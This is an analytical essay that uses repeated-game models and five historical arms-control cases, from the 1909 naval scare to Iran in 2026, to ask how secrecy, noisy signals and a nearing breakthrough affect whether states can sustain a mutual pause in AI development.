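Governments might not carry out this threat, because once the alarm had sounded, both would be better off if they agreed to overlook it. But if they expected to overlook it, the alarm would no longer deter cheating. The threat works only if something makes it hard to overlook the alarm, such as a treaty clause that suspends the limits automatically. Green and Porter assume an explicit agreement for a related reason, since the firms need to coordinate closely on when to stop and restart. A tacit understanding between governments would make this kind of breakdown less likely, but would also deter cheating less.

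Two of Green and Porter's other assumptions fit AI poorly. They assume an industry that is stable over time, but the temptation to break a pause changes near a breakthrough. They also assume a signal that every firm can see, but much of what one government knows about another's AI projects comes from its own intelligence services.

### Breakdown through false suspicion

A can falsely suspect B only if it thinks B might be the kind of party that cheats. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three problems that can lead to conflict. Misperception is imperfect observation of what an adversary did. Mistrust is uncertainty about the adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side believes, including what it believes about one's own beliefs. Green and Porter's cartel has only misperception.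 If mistrust is also present, an alarm can change A's opinion of B, and A may leave because it thinks B will keep cheating.

How suspicious A has to be before it leaves depends on what it would lose by staying. Suppose that continued restraint with an honest B is worth 14 to A, as in the example with clear signals, and that staying in while B cheats would cost A an amount *L*. Leaving is worth 0. A should leave if

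*chance that B is a cheat > 14 ÷ (14 + L)*

If *L* is also 14, A should leave once it puts the chance of cheating above 50%. If a rival's victory would be catastrophic for A and *L* is 126, A should leave once it puts that chance above 10%.

In the alarm example, a single alarm raises suspicion from 5% to 54% when signals are clear, but only to 14% when the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same. When *L* is 14, A leaves after the clear alarm but tolerates the noisy one, because A knows it is weak evidence. When *L* is 126, A leaves after either alarm. Honest parties set off the noisy alarm about seven times as often as the clear one.

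Poor signals therefore produce more breakdowns through false suspicion only when a party has so much to lose that it acts on weak evidence, which is most likely near a decisive capability. For this to happen, A must fear B's success far more than it values the pause, and must start with some doubt about B's honesty. If A were sure that B was honest, no alarm could persuade it otherwise.

Once suspicion has started a conflict, it can take a long time to end. In *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), two groups meet repeatedly over many generations. Neither knows whether the other consists of bad types who always act badly, and each sometimes mistakes a good action for a bad one. Such a mistake can start a spiral, because a group that thinks it is under attack responds in kind. As the spiral continues, it reveals less about the other side, and people eventually conclude that it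 probably began by mistake. They then try a good action, and cooperation can resume.

A later paper, *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), builds on this model to study private and public communication between groups. It summarises the central mechanism as private misperception combined with lasting doubt about what kind of adversary one faces. The hopeful half of the model, in which a spiral dissolves, is the harder half to rely on for a pause in AI, because it requires that both parties can still return to restraint. If either side finished a decisive system during the spiral, learning later that the spiral began by mistake would not help.

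The two kinds of breakdown need different remedies. If A already trusts B, more reassurance doesn't help, so the parties have to improve the alarm or change what happens after it goes off. If A doubts B, B could help by doing anything that is easier for an honest party than for a cheat, such as accepting an unusually intrusive inspection after an alarm.

### Better signals and milder punishments

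Better signals help in a much wider class of games than the simple one above. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proves that the set of outcomes players can sustain grows when the signal becomes more informative. By the statistician David Blackwell's definition, one signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by adding random errors to the first. Doubling the noise in the yearly reading makes it less informative in this sense.

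*Information in Repeated Games* (2005) applies Kandori's result to the cartel. If demand fluctuated less, firms could infer one another's output more accurately from the price, and they could sustain at least as much restraint. By the same reasoning, if secrecy only adds errors to what both parties see, it can't make more restraint possible. But the result concerns signals of the parties' actions. More information about how close a rival is to a breakthrough can reduce restraint, and some models in which this happens are relevant to the question of what to keep visible.

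The parties might also punish less severely. Suppose an alarm suspends the pause for ten years instead of ending it. With clear signals and a threshold of 1, restraint is then worth about 17.0 instead of 14.0, because false alarms do less damage. But the bearable temptation falls from 6.3 to 3.1, because a cheat also suffers less. Short suspensions are therefore enough only while the temptation is small. As a breakthrough approaches and the temptation grows, the parties need longer suspensions, so each false alarm does more damage.

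The parties may withstand a temptation of 3.1 better by keeping the permanent punishment but raising the threshold from 1 to about 1.48. Honest parties then trigger the punishment only once in about 640 years, and restraint is worth 19.4. This agrees with the economist David Pearce's argument, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that punishing mildly after a wide range of signals generally wastes more than punishing severely after a narrow range, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

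This advice relies on knowing the shape of the noise very accurately. The figure of 640 years comes from the far tail of a bell curve, where real errors are often much more common than the curve predicts. A government could not test the figure, because it would never have enough years of data on compliant rivals. If extreme readings occurred once in 40 years, permanent punishment would be a poor choice. Suspension would then be safer, although it also assumes that there will still be a pause to return to. A ten-year race towards advanced AI might be decided long before the pause was due to resume.

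The parties could instead reduce the temptation. Green and Porter mention a related result in which firms do best by producing somewhat more than a monopolist would. They give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be shorter and rarer. An AI agreement could similarly allow limited development, so that the parties would gain less by exceeding the limit. This would help only if the permitted work did not bring them much closer to a decisive capability.

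### Alarms that only one side sees

In the simple game, both parties see the alarm and know that the pause is over. But in practice, A's spies may report that B has a secret data centre without B knowing about the report. If A then resumes its programme, an honest B sees what looks like an unprovoked violation and can't tell whether A is responding to bad intelligence or has been looking for an excuse.

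Private alarms also make it hard to keep the threat credible. If A is certain that B complies, A must regard a report of cheating as false. B doesn't know about the report and expects no response, so A would do better to ignore it. But if B realises this, B can cheat safely. A shared alarm avoids this problem because each side expects the other to stop complying and would only lose by continuing alone.

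Kandori (2002), in *Introduction to repeated games with private monitoring*, traces the complexity of such games to this lack of common information. Cooperation is still possible. Sugaya (2012) proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, provided that each can receive enough different signals. But a party that expects a decisive capability within a few years may lack that patience. The strategies in such proofs can also be very intricate, and nothing suggests that governments would find them unaided.

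A and B could avoid part of the problem by agreeing that an alarm counts only after the side raising it has shown the other its evidence. This would turn private evidence into a shared signal, but A might have to reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities.

### How much time is left to respond

In the repeated game, a cheat gains immediately, and all that matters is whether an alarm follows. A secret AI programme needs time, so the response window matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause between a leading AI country and a follower.

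In the main example, the follower is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During a mutual pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap stays the same. But both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. It would need 12 months if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

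The rest of the model is about incentives. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. Monitoring produces findings at a rate of *m* a month when a rival is cheating, so the chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If A finds the violation in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race. Cheating therefore pays

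*e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0*

This is no better than 2.5 when *mw* is at least the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.383, so monitoring must produce at least 0.383/*w* findings a month. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The chance of a finding inside the window is only 32%, but the prospect of a race makes that enough to deter cheating.

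Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will join if its monitoring costs more than 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Can restraint be supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
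| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, restraint remains supportable until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a cheat to catch up and the game stops applying. If monitoring costs twice as much, restraint isn't supportable even at the start.

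Slow reactions also shorten the period in which restraint can be sustained. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, restraint can be sustained only until month 10.9. If a government spent two months arguing about whether an ambiguous finding was real, the delay would have the same effect.

### Concealment as a higher price for monitoring

Secrecy fits into Gan's model as an increase in the effort needed for each finding, although Gan doesn't model it directly. Suppose there is just enough monitoring to deter cheating, and B then improves its concealment so that A's existing effort produces findings only half as often. The chance of detecting a violation within 12 months falls from 32% to 17%. A cheat can now expect 0.83 × 3.2 + 0.17 × 1.0, or about 2.8, against 2.5 for complying, so cheating becomes the better choice even though the payoffs and the window have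 not changed.

A could restore deterrence by doubling its monitoring effort, but each country's monitoring burden would then be about 1.72, more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. If concealment raised the effort needed for each finding by about 74% or more, the pause would be unworkable from the start. With a smaller increase, the pause could start but would have to end sooner.

Secrecy and a nearby breakthrough work together against restraint most clearly through the cost of monitoring. Monitoring must produce more findings per month as the window shrinks, and secrecy makes each finding more expensive. In the example, restraint can still be supported at month 18, but a rise of only about 3% in the cost of monitoring would end it.

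In the model, every finding is true and public, so more monitoring helps as long as the countries can afford it. In practice, more monitoring would probably also produce more false findings. If false findings against an honest country arrived at just a tenth of the initial rate for true ones, the country would have about an 11% chance of facing one during a 36-month pause. Gan lists false findings and private monitoring among the things that could make agreement harder.

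The model also leaves out the security risk of transparency, which is the main obstacle to arms control in Coe and Vaynman's account. Including that risk would leave less room for an agreement, especially late in the pause, when the countries need the most monitoring.

### Which results depend on the chosen numbers

None of the inputs to these models is an estimate of what governments want. Changing them moves the answers a great deal. In the repeated game, the bearable temptation is proportional to *c*, and it depends heavily on patience:

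| Discount factor | Bearable temptation, clear signals | Bearable temptation, doubled noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 77% |

Each figure uses the best threshold for its case. Patient parties with noisy signals can resist more temptation than impatient parties with clear ones, so a government's time horizon may matter as much as its ability to monitor others. But in every row, doubling the noise cuts the temptation that parties can resist by more than half.

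That direction doesn't depend on alarms, thresholds or permanent punishments. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, establish a limit for any strategies the players might use, with public or private signals:

*gain from cheating ≤ √( d ÷ (1 − d) × detectability × payoff variance )*

The gain is an average over the course of the game. Detectability measures how differently the signals behave when someone cheats. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoffs vary during play, which limits the available rewards and punishments. In the alarm example, doubling the noise reduces detectability from about 53.6 to 1.7. If patience and payoff variance stay the same, the limit falls by a factor of about 5.6. The limit applies to every agreement, however clever, and many agreements won't come close to it.

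Other results depend on what the particular parties stand to gain or lose. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on AI chips with built-in controls that could verify how they are used, offers a simple model in which detecting cheating ends the agreement and starts a race. It assigns a value of 1 to restraint and 1.5 to winning the race, and assumes a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection would keep that chance near 50%, while a long secret head start would raise it.

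If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls from 74% to about 56%, so even a small head start would make cheating attractive. A greater fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. If winning is worth 1.5, a party that put the risk of a race ending in catastrophe above one in three would never want to cheat, however well it could hide it. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, and admit that this may make restraint look more stable than it is. Like Gan, they leave out false alarms.

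Gan's dates are just as sensitive to its assumptions. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, restraint can be supported only until month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no pause can start at the original monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost. A verified commitment by both countries to do the same safety research would move the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes restraint safer and so more valuable.

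In this model, greater danger doesn't always make restraint easier to sustain. At the scenario's own level of risk, where racing from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let cheating continue than join the race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous, and at the original monitoring cost, restraint can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

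Gan also assumes that a follower gains a lasting advantage by overtaking the leader's frozen models. In the same example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake those models, but the leader would still reach TED-AI first after restarting on schedule. If the race were decided only by who reached TED-AI first, the follower would lose despite its secret progress, and the 12-month window would greatly exaggerate the danger.

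These choices affect how fast the window shrinks less than they affect when restraint fails. The window shrinks whenever the follower can do its own research and its computing power keeps growing while the models do not improve. The *AI 2040* scenario would have this problem, since it lets computing power grow during the slowdown. Limiting chips as well as research would slow the shrinking, and stopping the growth in chips entirely would stop it, at least until somebody found a better algorithm.

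## Cases in which hidden activity ended or strained restraint

The five historical cases below help show whether restraint has broken down in the way a model suggests it might. In each case, unlike in the early research on fission and fusion, a formal or informal limit on a weapon was in force, and one government suspected another of hidden work that threatened that limit.

### The Anglo-German naval scare, 1908–1909

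In 1908 Britain and Germany had no agreement to limit their navies, but German law set a timetable for building battleships, and Britain planned around it. That year Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts, a new type of large battleship. This was mutual restraint only in a loose sense, and it depended on Britain's belief that Germany would not suddenly build more.

Britain also relied on its speed. If Germany began extra ships, Britain could begin its own later and still finish first, so it had time to wait for firm evidence. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how this confidence faded after 1905, as reports came in about the growth of German shipyards and of the Krupp gun works. In May 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, estimated that Britain could build at most six dreadnoughts a year, taking two years for each. In July its director of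 naval intelligence, Captain Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. Britain seemed to be losing the time it had to wait before responding, though nobody yet had firm evidence that Germany meant to use its growing capacity.

On 13 October a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships from the next year's programme to shipyards, about six months early and before parliament had voted the money. Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed the report. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig repeatedly refused to let him in, and he concluded that it was hiding an early start.

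Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms firm Vickers who gathered information for the Admiralty, couldn't get into the yard either. In early 1909 he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the contract was due. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

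The Admiralty concluded that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and possibly 21. Britain expected to have 18.

| German dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Most that Britain expected before the scare | 13 |
| British forecast with secret acceleration | 17 |
| British worst case | 21 |
| Ships that Germany actually had | 10 |

In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted in parliament that he had promised contracts for two ships the previous autumn, before the official contract date of 1 April 1909. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official date. Neither ship entered service early.

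The forecast of 17 ships was seven too high. The supposed acceleration accounts for only four of those, because the earlier figure of 13 was already three too high. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because armour plate arrived late and the navy made hasty design changes. British visitors had seen how big and well organised the factories were, but had much less chance of seeing these delays.

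The Admiralty had probably also heard an innocent explanation. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later said he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep their shipyards busy during a slump. A letter that Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, wrote ten days after meeting Dumas supports his account. But Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and once the British caught him ordering them early, they no longer believed his assurances about when the ships would be finished. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

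Seligmann argues that the Admiralty's leaders believed their own warnings, although some historians have suspected them of exaggerating the danger to get more money. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, had been known for cutting military spending, and he risked his career by demanding eight new ships. In its internal papers, the navy still treated the early contracts as a fact in 1913, when it no longer needed them to win an argument.

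Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts, four at once and four more if they proved necessary. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Germans then feared a British attack, while the British feared secret German shipbuilding.

The scare also gave both governments a reason to share information. Seligmann's *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (2024) describes how a new British attaché promoted an exchange of naval information after he arrived in Berlin in August 1910. In April 1911 McKenna announced that the two countries had agreed in principle to exchange information on their shipbuilding progress (Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911)). Two weeks later a member of parliament asked whether the information would arrive before or after the government presented its yearly naval budget, and the minister would not say (Hansard (1911)). Figures that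 came after the budget could not have prevented another panic over it.

The two governments never carried out the exchange. Winston Churchill, who succeeded McKenna, publicly proposed a "holiday" from building battleships three times before 1914, according to the International Churchill Society, but no agreement followed. The scare was only part of the reason, as Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused.

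### Japan and the London Naval Treaty of 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and allowed Japan three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. Japan came to resent the lower share. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936, and in January 1936 it walked out of a London conference meant to produce a replacement.

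Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March 1936. It kept the limit of 35,000 tons and required the parties to tell one another about new warships before building them. It also allowed them to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so.

By early 1938 the three governments had received persistent reports that Japan was building larger battleships. On 5 February they asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and said that without one they would assume the reports were true. Japan refused a week later. In June the three powers raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, although Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being.

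Their suspicion was correct, but they underestimated the ships. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and a sister ship in March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, the largest on any battleship. The Japanese navy hid the ships behind screens and recorded a smaller gun size in its official papers. The United States learned the ships' true size and armament only much later.

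Japan had a clear reason for secrecy. It couldn't build as many ships as the United States, so it wanted individually stronger ones. Its planners expected the Americans to be slow to build ships of the same size, because ships that large would not fit through the Panama Canal. The case meets Green and Long's two conditions for concealment, since the advantage was unique and rivals could counter it if they learned of it early enough.

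Japan's silence was also strong evidence. If Japan had been building nothing above 35,000 tons, it could have said so without revealing much. It might still have kept quiet out of national pride, and in its official reply it complained that limiting the size of ships was unfair without also limiting their number. But the three governments already had the reports, so they didn't have to rely on the silence alone.

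Japan had openly given up restraint more than a year before the exchange of notes, so secrecy didn't end it. But secrecy did loosen the restraint of the other three. They had agreed in advance on how to respond, rather like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, so they could raise the limit without abandoning the treaty. War in Europe ended what was left of the treaty in 1939.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

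By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They relied on public statements and had no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to announce any resumption first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

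American instruments could detect large explosions in the air, which produce pressure waves and radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were much harder to identify because they can resemble earthquakes. American scientists also worked out that exploding a bomb in a large cavern would muffle it. Some officials therefore suspected that the Soviets were already testing in secret. In August 1961 a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that secret testing was possible, but that it had no evidence either way. Russia's 1996 list of Soviet tests contains none between November 1958 and September 1961, so the suspicion was probably wrong.

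The Soviet Union hid its preparations for nuclear tests that it then conducted openly. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading bomb designers, recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The laboratories could design new bombs without exploding anything, so instruments built to detect explosions could not reveal their work. American spy planes had stopped flying over the Soviet Union after it shot one down in May 1960. The first photographic satellites covered only part of the country, and even excellent photographs would not have revealed Khrushchev's decision.

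Moscow surprised Kennedy by announcing on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb on 1 September. Dozens of tests followed within about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The secret preparations gave the Soviets a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

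The Americans had hidden some work too. From 1960, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos carried out secret experiments in which nuclear material released less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower's government decided that these didn't count as weapons tests, though Soviet officials might have disagreed if they had found out.

In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear testing without inspections. But inspectors who looked only for explosions would have found the Soviets in compliance until the day they resumed testing, because neither side had promised not to prepare for tests. A moratorium that allows such preparation gives an advantage to whichever side decides to leave first.

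Secrecy increased what the Soviet Union gained by leaving the testing moratorium, but there is little sign that it caused the decision to leave. Khrushchev was in a confrontation with the West over Berlin, where East Germany began building the wall on 13 August 1961. He also complained about France, an American ally that had been testing since February 1960. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

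### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It kept economic sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that Iraq had done so. This restraint was less mutual than a treaty between rivals because other states had imposed it, but Iraq still had something to gain by complying.

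Iraq complied in a way it could not prove. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on captured Iraqi records, describes how Saddam Hussein ordered uranium enrichment work to resume, then changed his mind. He had the forbidden weapons destroyed, many in secret, along with records that could have confirmed the destruction. Hussein Kamil, his son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, had argued that Iraq should declare only what the inspectors already knew.

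As part of the cover-up, workers at one laboratory stripped the buildings to the frame, removed the topsoil and put up a replica that contained no detectable enriched uranium. The scientist in charge of this work at first thought that Saddam wanted to restart the programme later, but by 1993 he had concluded that the deception was mostly a reaction to foreign pressure.

In August 1995, Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors about biological warheads and a rushed attempt in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials quickly gathered the hidden documents, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. According to a 2004 CIA review, the officials were genuinely trying to disclose what they had hidden while saving face, and major concealment ended in 1995.

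When Iraq belatedly admitted its past cheating, foreign analysts learned that it had fooled them for years and became more willing to believe that it still was. Such an admission may show that a government has become more honest, but it also shows how well the government can hide things. In Iraq's case the second effect was stronger, so the admission made a false suspicion more likely.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how both further revelations and continued denial made it less likely that the sanctions on Iraq would end. Saddam's officials also struggled to carry out a consistent policy, partly because they feared his reaction to new disclosures even when he had authorised them.

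*Sanctions with Inspectors* places more of the blame on the United States. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. An Iraqi government that expected punishment whatever it did had little reason to be open. The study finds no new support in the records for a popular alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he still had the weapons.

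These accounts are compatible with Coe and Vaynman's view that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect his own security, but they point to different remedies. If Saddam mainly feared for his life, less intrusive inspections would have helped. If he mainly doubted that sanctions would end, he needed a believable promise that they would. If his officials were too frightened to speak, they might have given poor answers even after such a promise.

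Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. Before they returned in November 2002, the American and British governments asserted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and American intelligence agencies judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The inspectors were more cautious in their reports. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though Iraq still couldn't account for everything it had once possessed.

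The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that it quickly became clear that the suspected weapons of mass destruction did not exist. Years of concealment had fed the false suspicion that preceded the war. But monitoring was better when the war began than it had been for four years, so poor information can't fully explain the war. Some American leaders had wanted to remove Saddam anyway, and clear proof of disarmament might not have stopped them.

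### Iran from 2021

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that splits easily. Power stations need a few per cent and bombs about 90%. The agreement set a limit of 3.67% and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, more access than usual.

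This restraint ended openly. The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran also ended the additional inspections, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the agreement.

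The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost what it calls continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. While it monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, it could compare the number made with the number installed. After several years without this monitoring, it could no longer rule out that Iran had made extra machines and stored them elsewhere. The IAEA says it will never be able to restore this knowledge, even if Iran readmits all its inspectors.

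Iran was hiding some activities, but inspectors still visited the known enrichment plants under an older agreement, so they knew much more about the uranium than about the machines. They reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60% on 17 May 2025, up 133.8 kilograms since February (AFP's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025)). By the agency's usual measure, this was enough for nine or ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. An Iranian official pointed out that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections in 32 states had taken place in Iran, as UNB reported.

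In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a secret, organised Iranian nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not credibly explained them (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* argued that this earlier work and Iran's growing stock of uranium would help it build a weapon quickly if it chose to. It urged both sides to keep negotiating.

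Israel's government alleged that Iran had recently taken steps to build a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building one, although President Trump rejected that view in June. Iran denied wanting one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said after Israel's attacks on Iran began that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

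On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran told the agency that it would open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the strikes ended two days later.

The bombing damaged the plants and ended most of the monitoring. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law. By the agency's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors have not been able to verify that stockpile since. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according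 to the text of an agency report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site.

On 27 February 2026 the agency again called for urgent access. The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* noted that the American government could use the report to argue that Iran was not being transparent. Trump had already gathered forces in the region, and war broke out the next day. In June the two sides signed an outline agreement to end it, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

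In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By mid-November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. They had still not seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan, about which the agency was "increasingly concerned" (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared uranium in peaceful use. This means only that inspectors don't know whether Iran has done so, and is not a finding that Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme.

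Governments disagree about who is to blame for the lack of access. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency must condemn the strikes before it could demand access, and that Iran had built underground sites to protect them from attack, not to hide them (JNS's *Iran*).

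Iran also says that its enemies use inspections as a cover for attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action followed findings by the agency in both 2025 and 2026. This doesn't show that the findings caused the military action. The United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran claims could tempt inspectors to spy. An honest government could worry about this as easily as one that had decided to build a bomb.

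### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Was a breakthrough near? | Did concealment rise? | Was the suspicion true? | What ended or strained restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare | No new weapon, but Britain feared for its lead | Yes, around the early contracts | Partly. Germany ordered ships early but did not finish them early. | The suspicion made Britain build more. A wider rivalry blocked limits. |
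| Japan | Yes, though only a stronger battleship | Yes | Yes, and the ships were larger than suspected | Japan left openly over its lower share. Its secrecy then loosened the others' limits. |
| Test moratorium | Not a decisive one, but both sides wanted better warheads | Yes, around the preparations | Probably not, as to secret tests. The real preparations caught Kennedy by surprise. | Mainly the Berlin crisis and the Soviet wish to test |
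| Iraq | No, after 1991 | It was high from 1991 and fell after 1995 | No, by 2003 | A false suspicion, together with an American wish to remove Saddam |
| Iran | Yes, in enrichment | Yes, from 2021, and far more after the strikes | Unresolved | The American withdrawal ended the agreement. Lost access then added to a wider conflict. |

None of the five cases follows the whole sequence, in which a breakthrough nears, secrecy rises, and a false suspicion causes an agreement to collapse. The naval scare comes fairly close, but Britain and Germany had no agreement that could collapse. Iraq is the clearest case of false suspicion, but it was no longer near a nuclear weapon. Japan was hiding a real advance, and its rivals' suspicions were correct. In Iran, much of the secrecy came after the agreement had failed, partly as retaliation, so the order of events was nearly reversed.

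A wider political conflict also weakened restraint in every case. Secrecy affected the size and timing of the response. Britain might have ordered fewer ships in 1909 if it had known how slowly German yards worked, and the United States could have prepared for tests in 1961 if it had known of Khrushchev's plans. It is harder to name a case in which openness alone would have preserved restraint.

The suspicious governments were often better at detecting that a rival was hiding something than at working out what it was. The British detected the early contracts but were wrong about completion dates. The Americans were right that Iraq had lied for years but wrong about what it still had. This suggests that during a pause in AI, a government could detect unusual secrecy at a rival's laboratory and still be badly wrong about the project inside.

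### Restraint that survived secrecy

Each of the five cases is known because something went wrong, which may make secrecy look more dangerous than it is. Suppose states had made 100 arrangements to hold back weapons, 80 amid heavy secrecy and 20 without it, and a quarter of each group failed. A historian who studied only the 25 failures would find heavy secrecy in 20 of them, or 80%, even though secrecy made no difference. To measure the effect of secrecy, the historian would also have to study the arrangements that lasted.

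Between January 2016 and May 2019, inspectors verified that Iran was carrying out the nuclear agreement, although it had never fully explained its earlier secret programme. This secrecy about the past was compatible with a period of restraint because inspectors could check the current limits directly.

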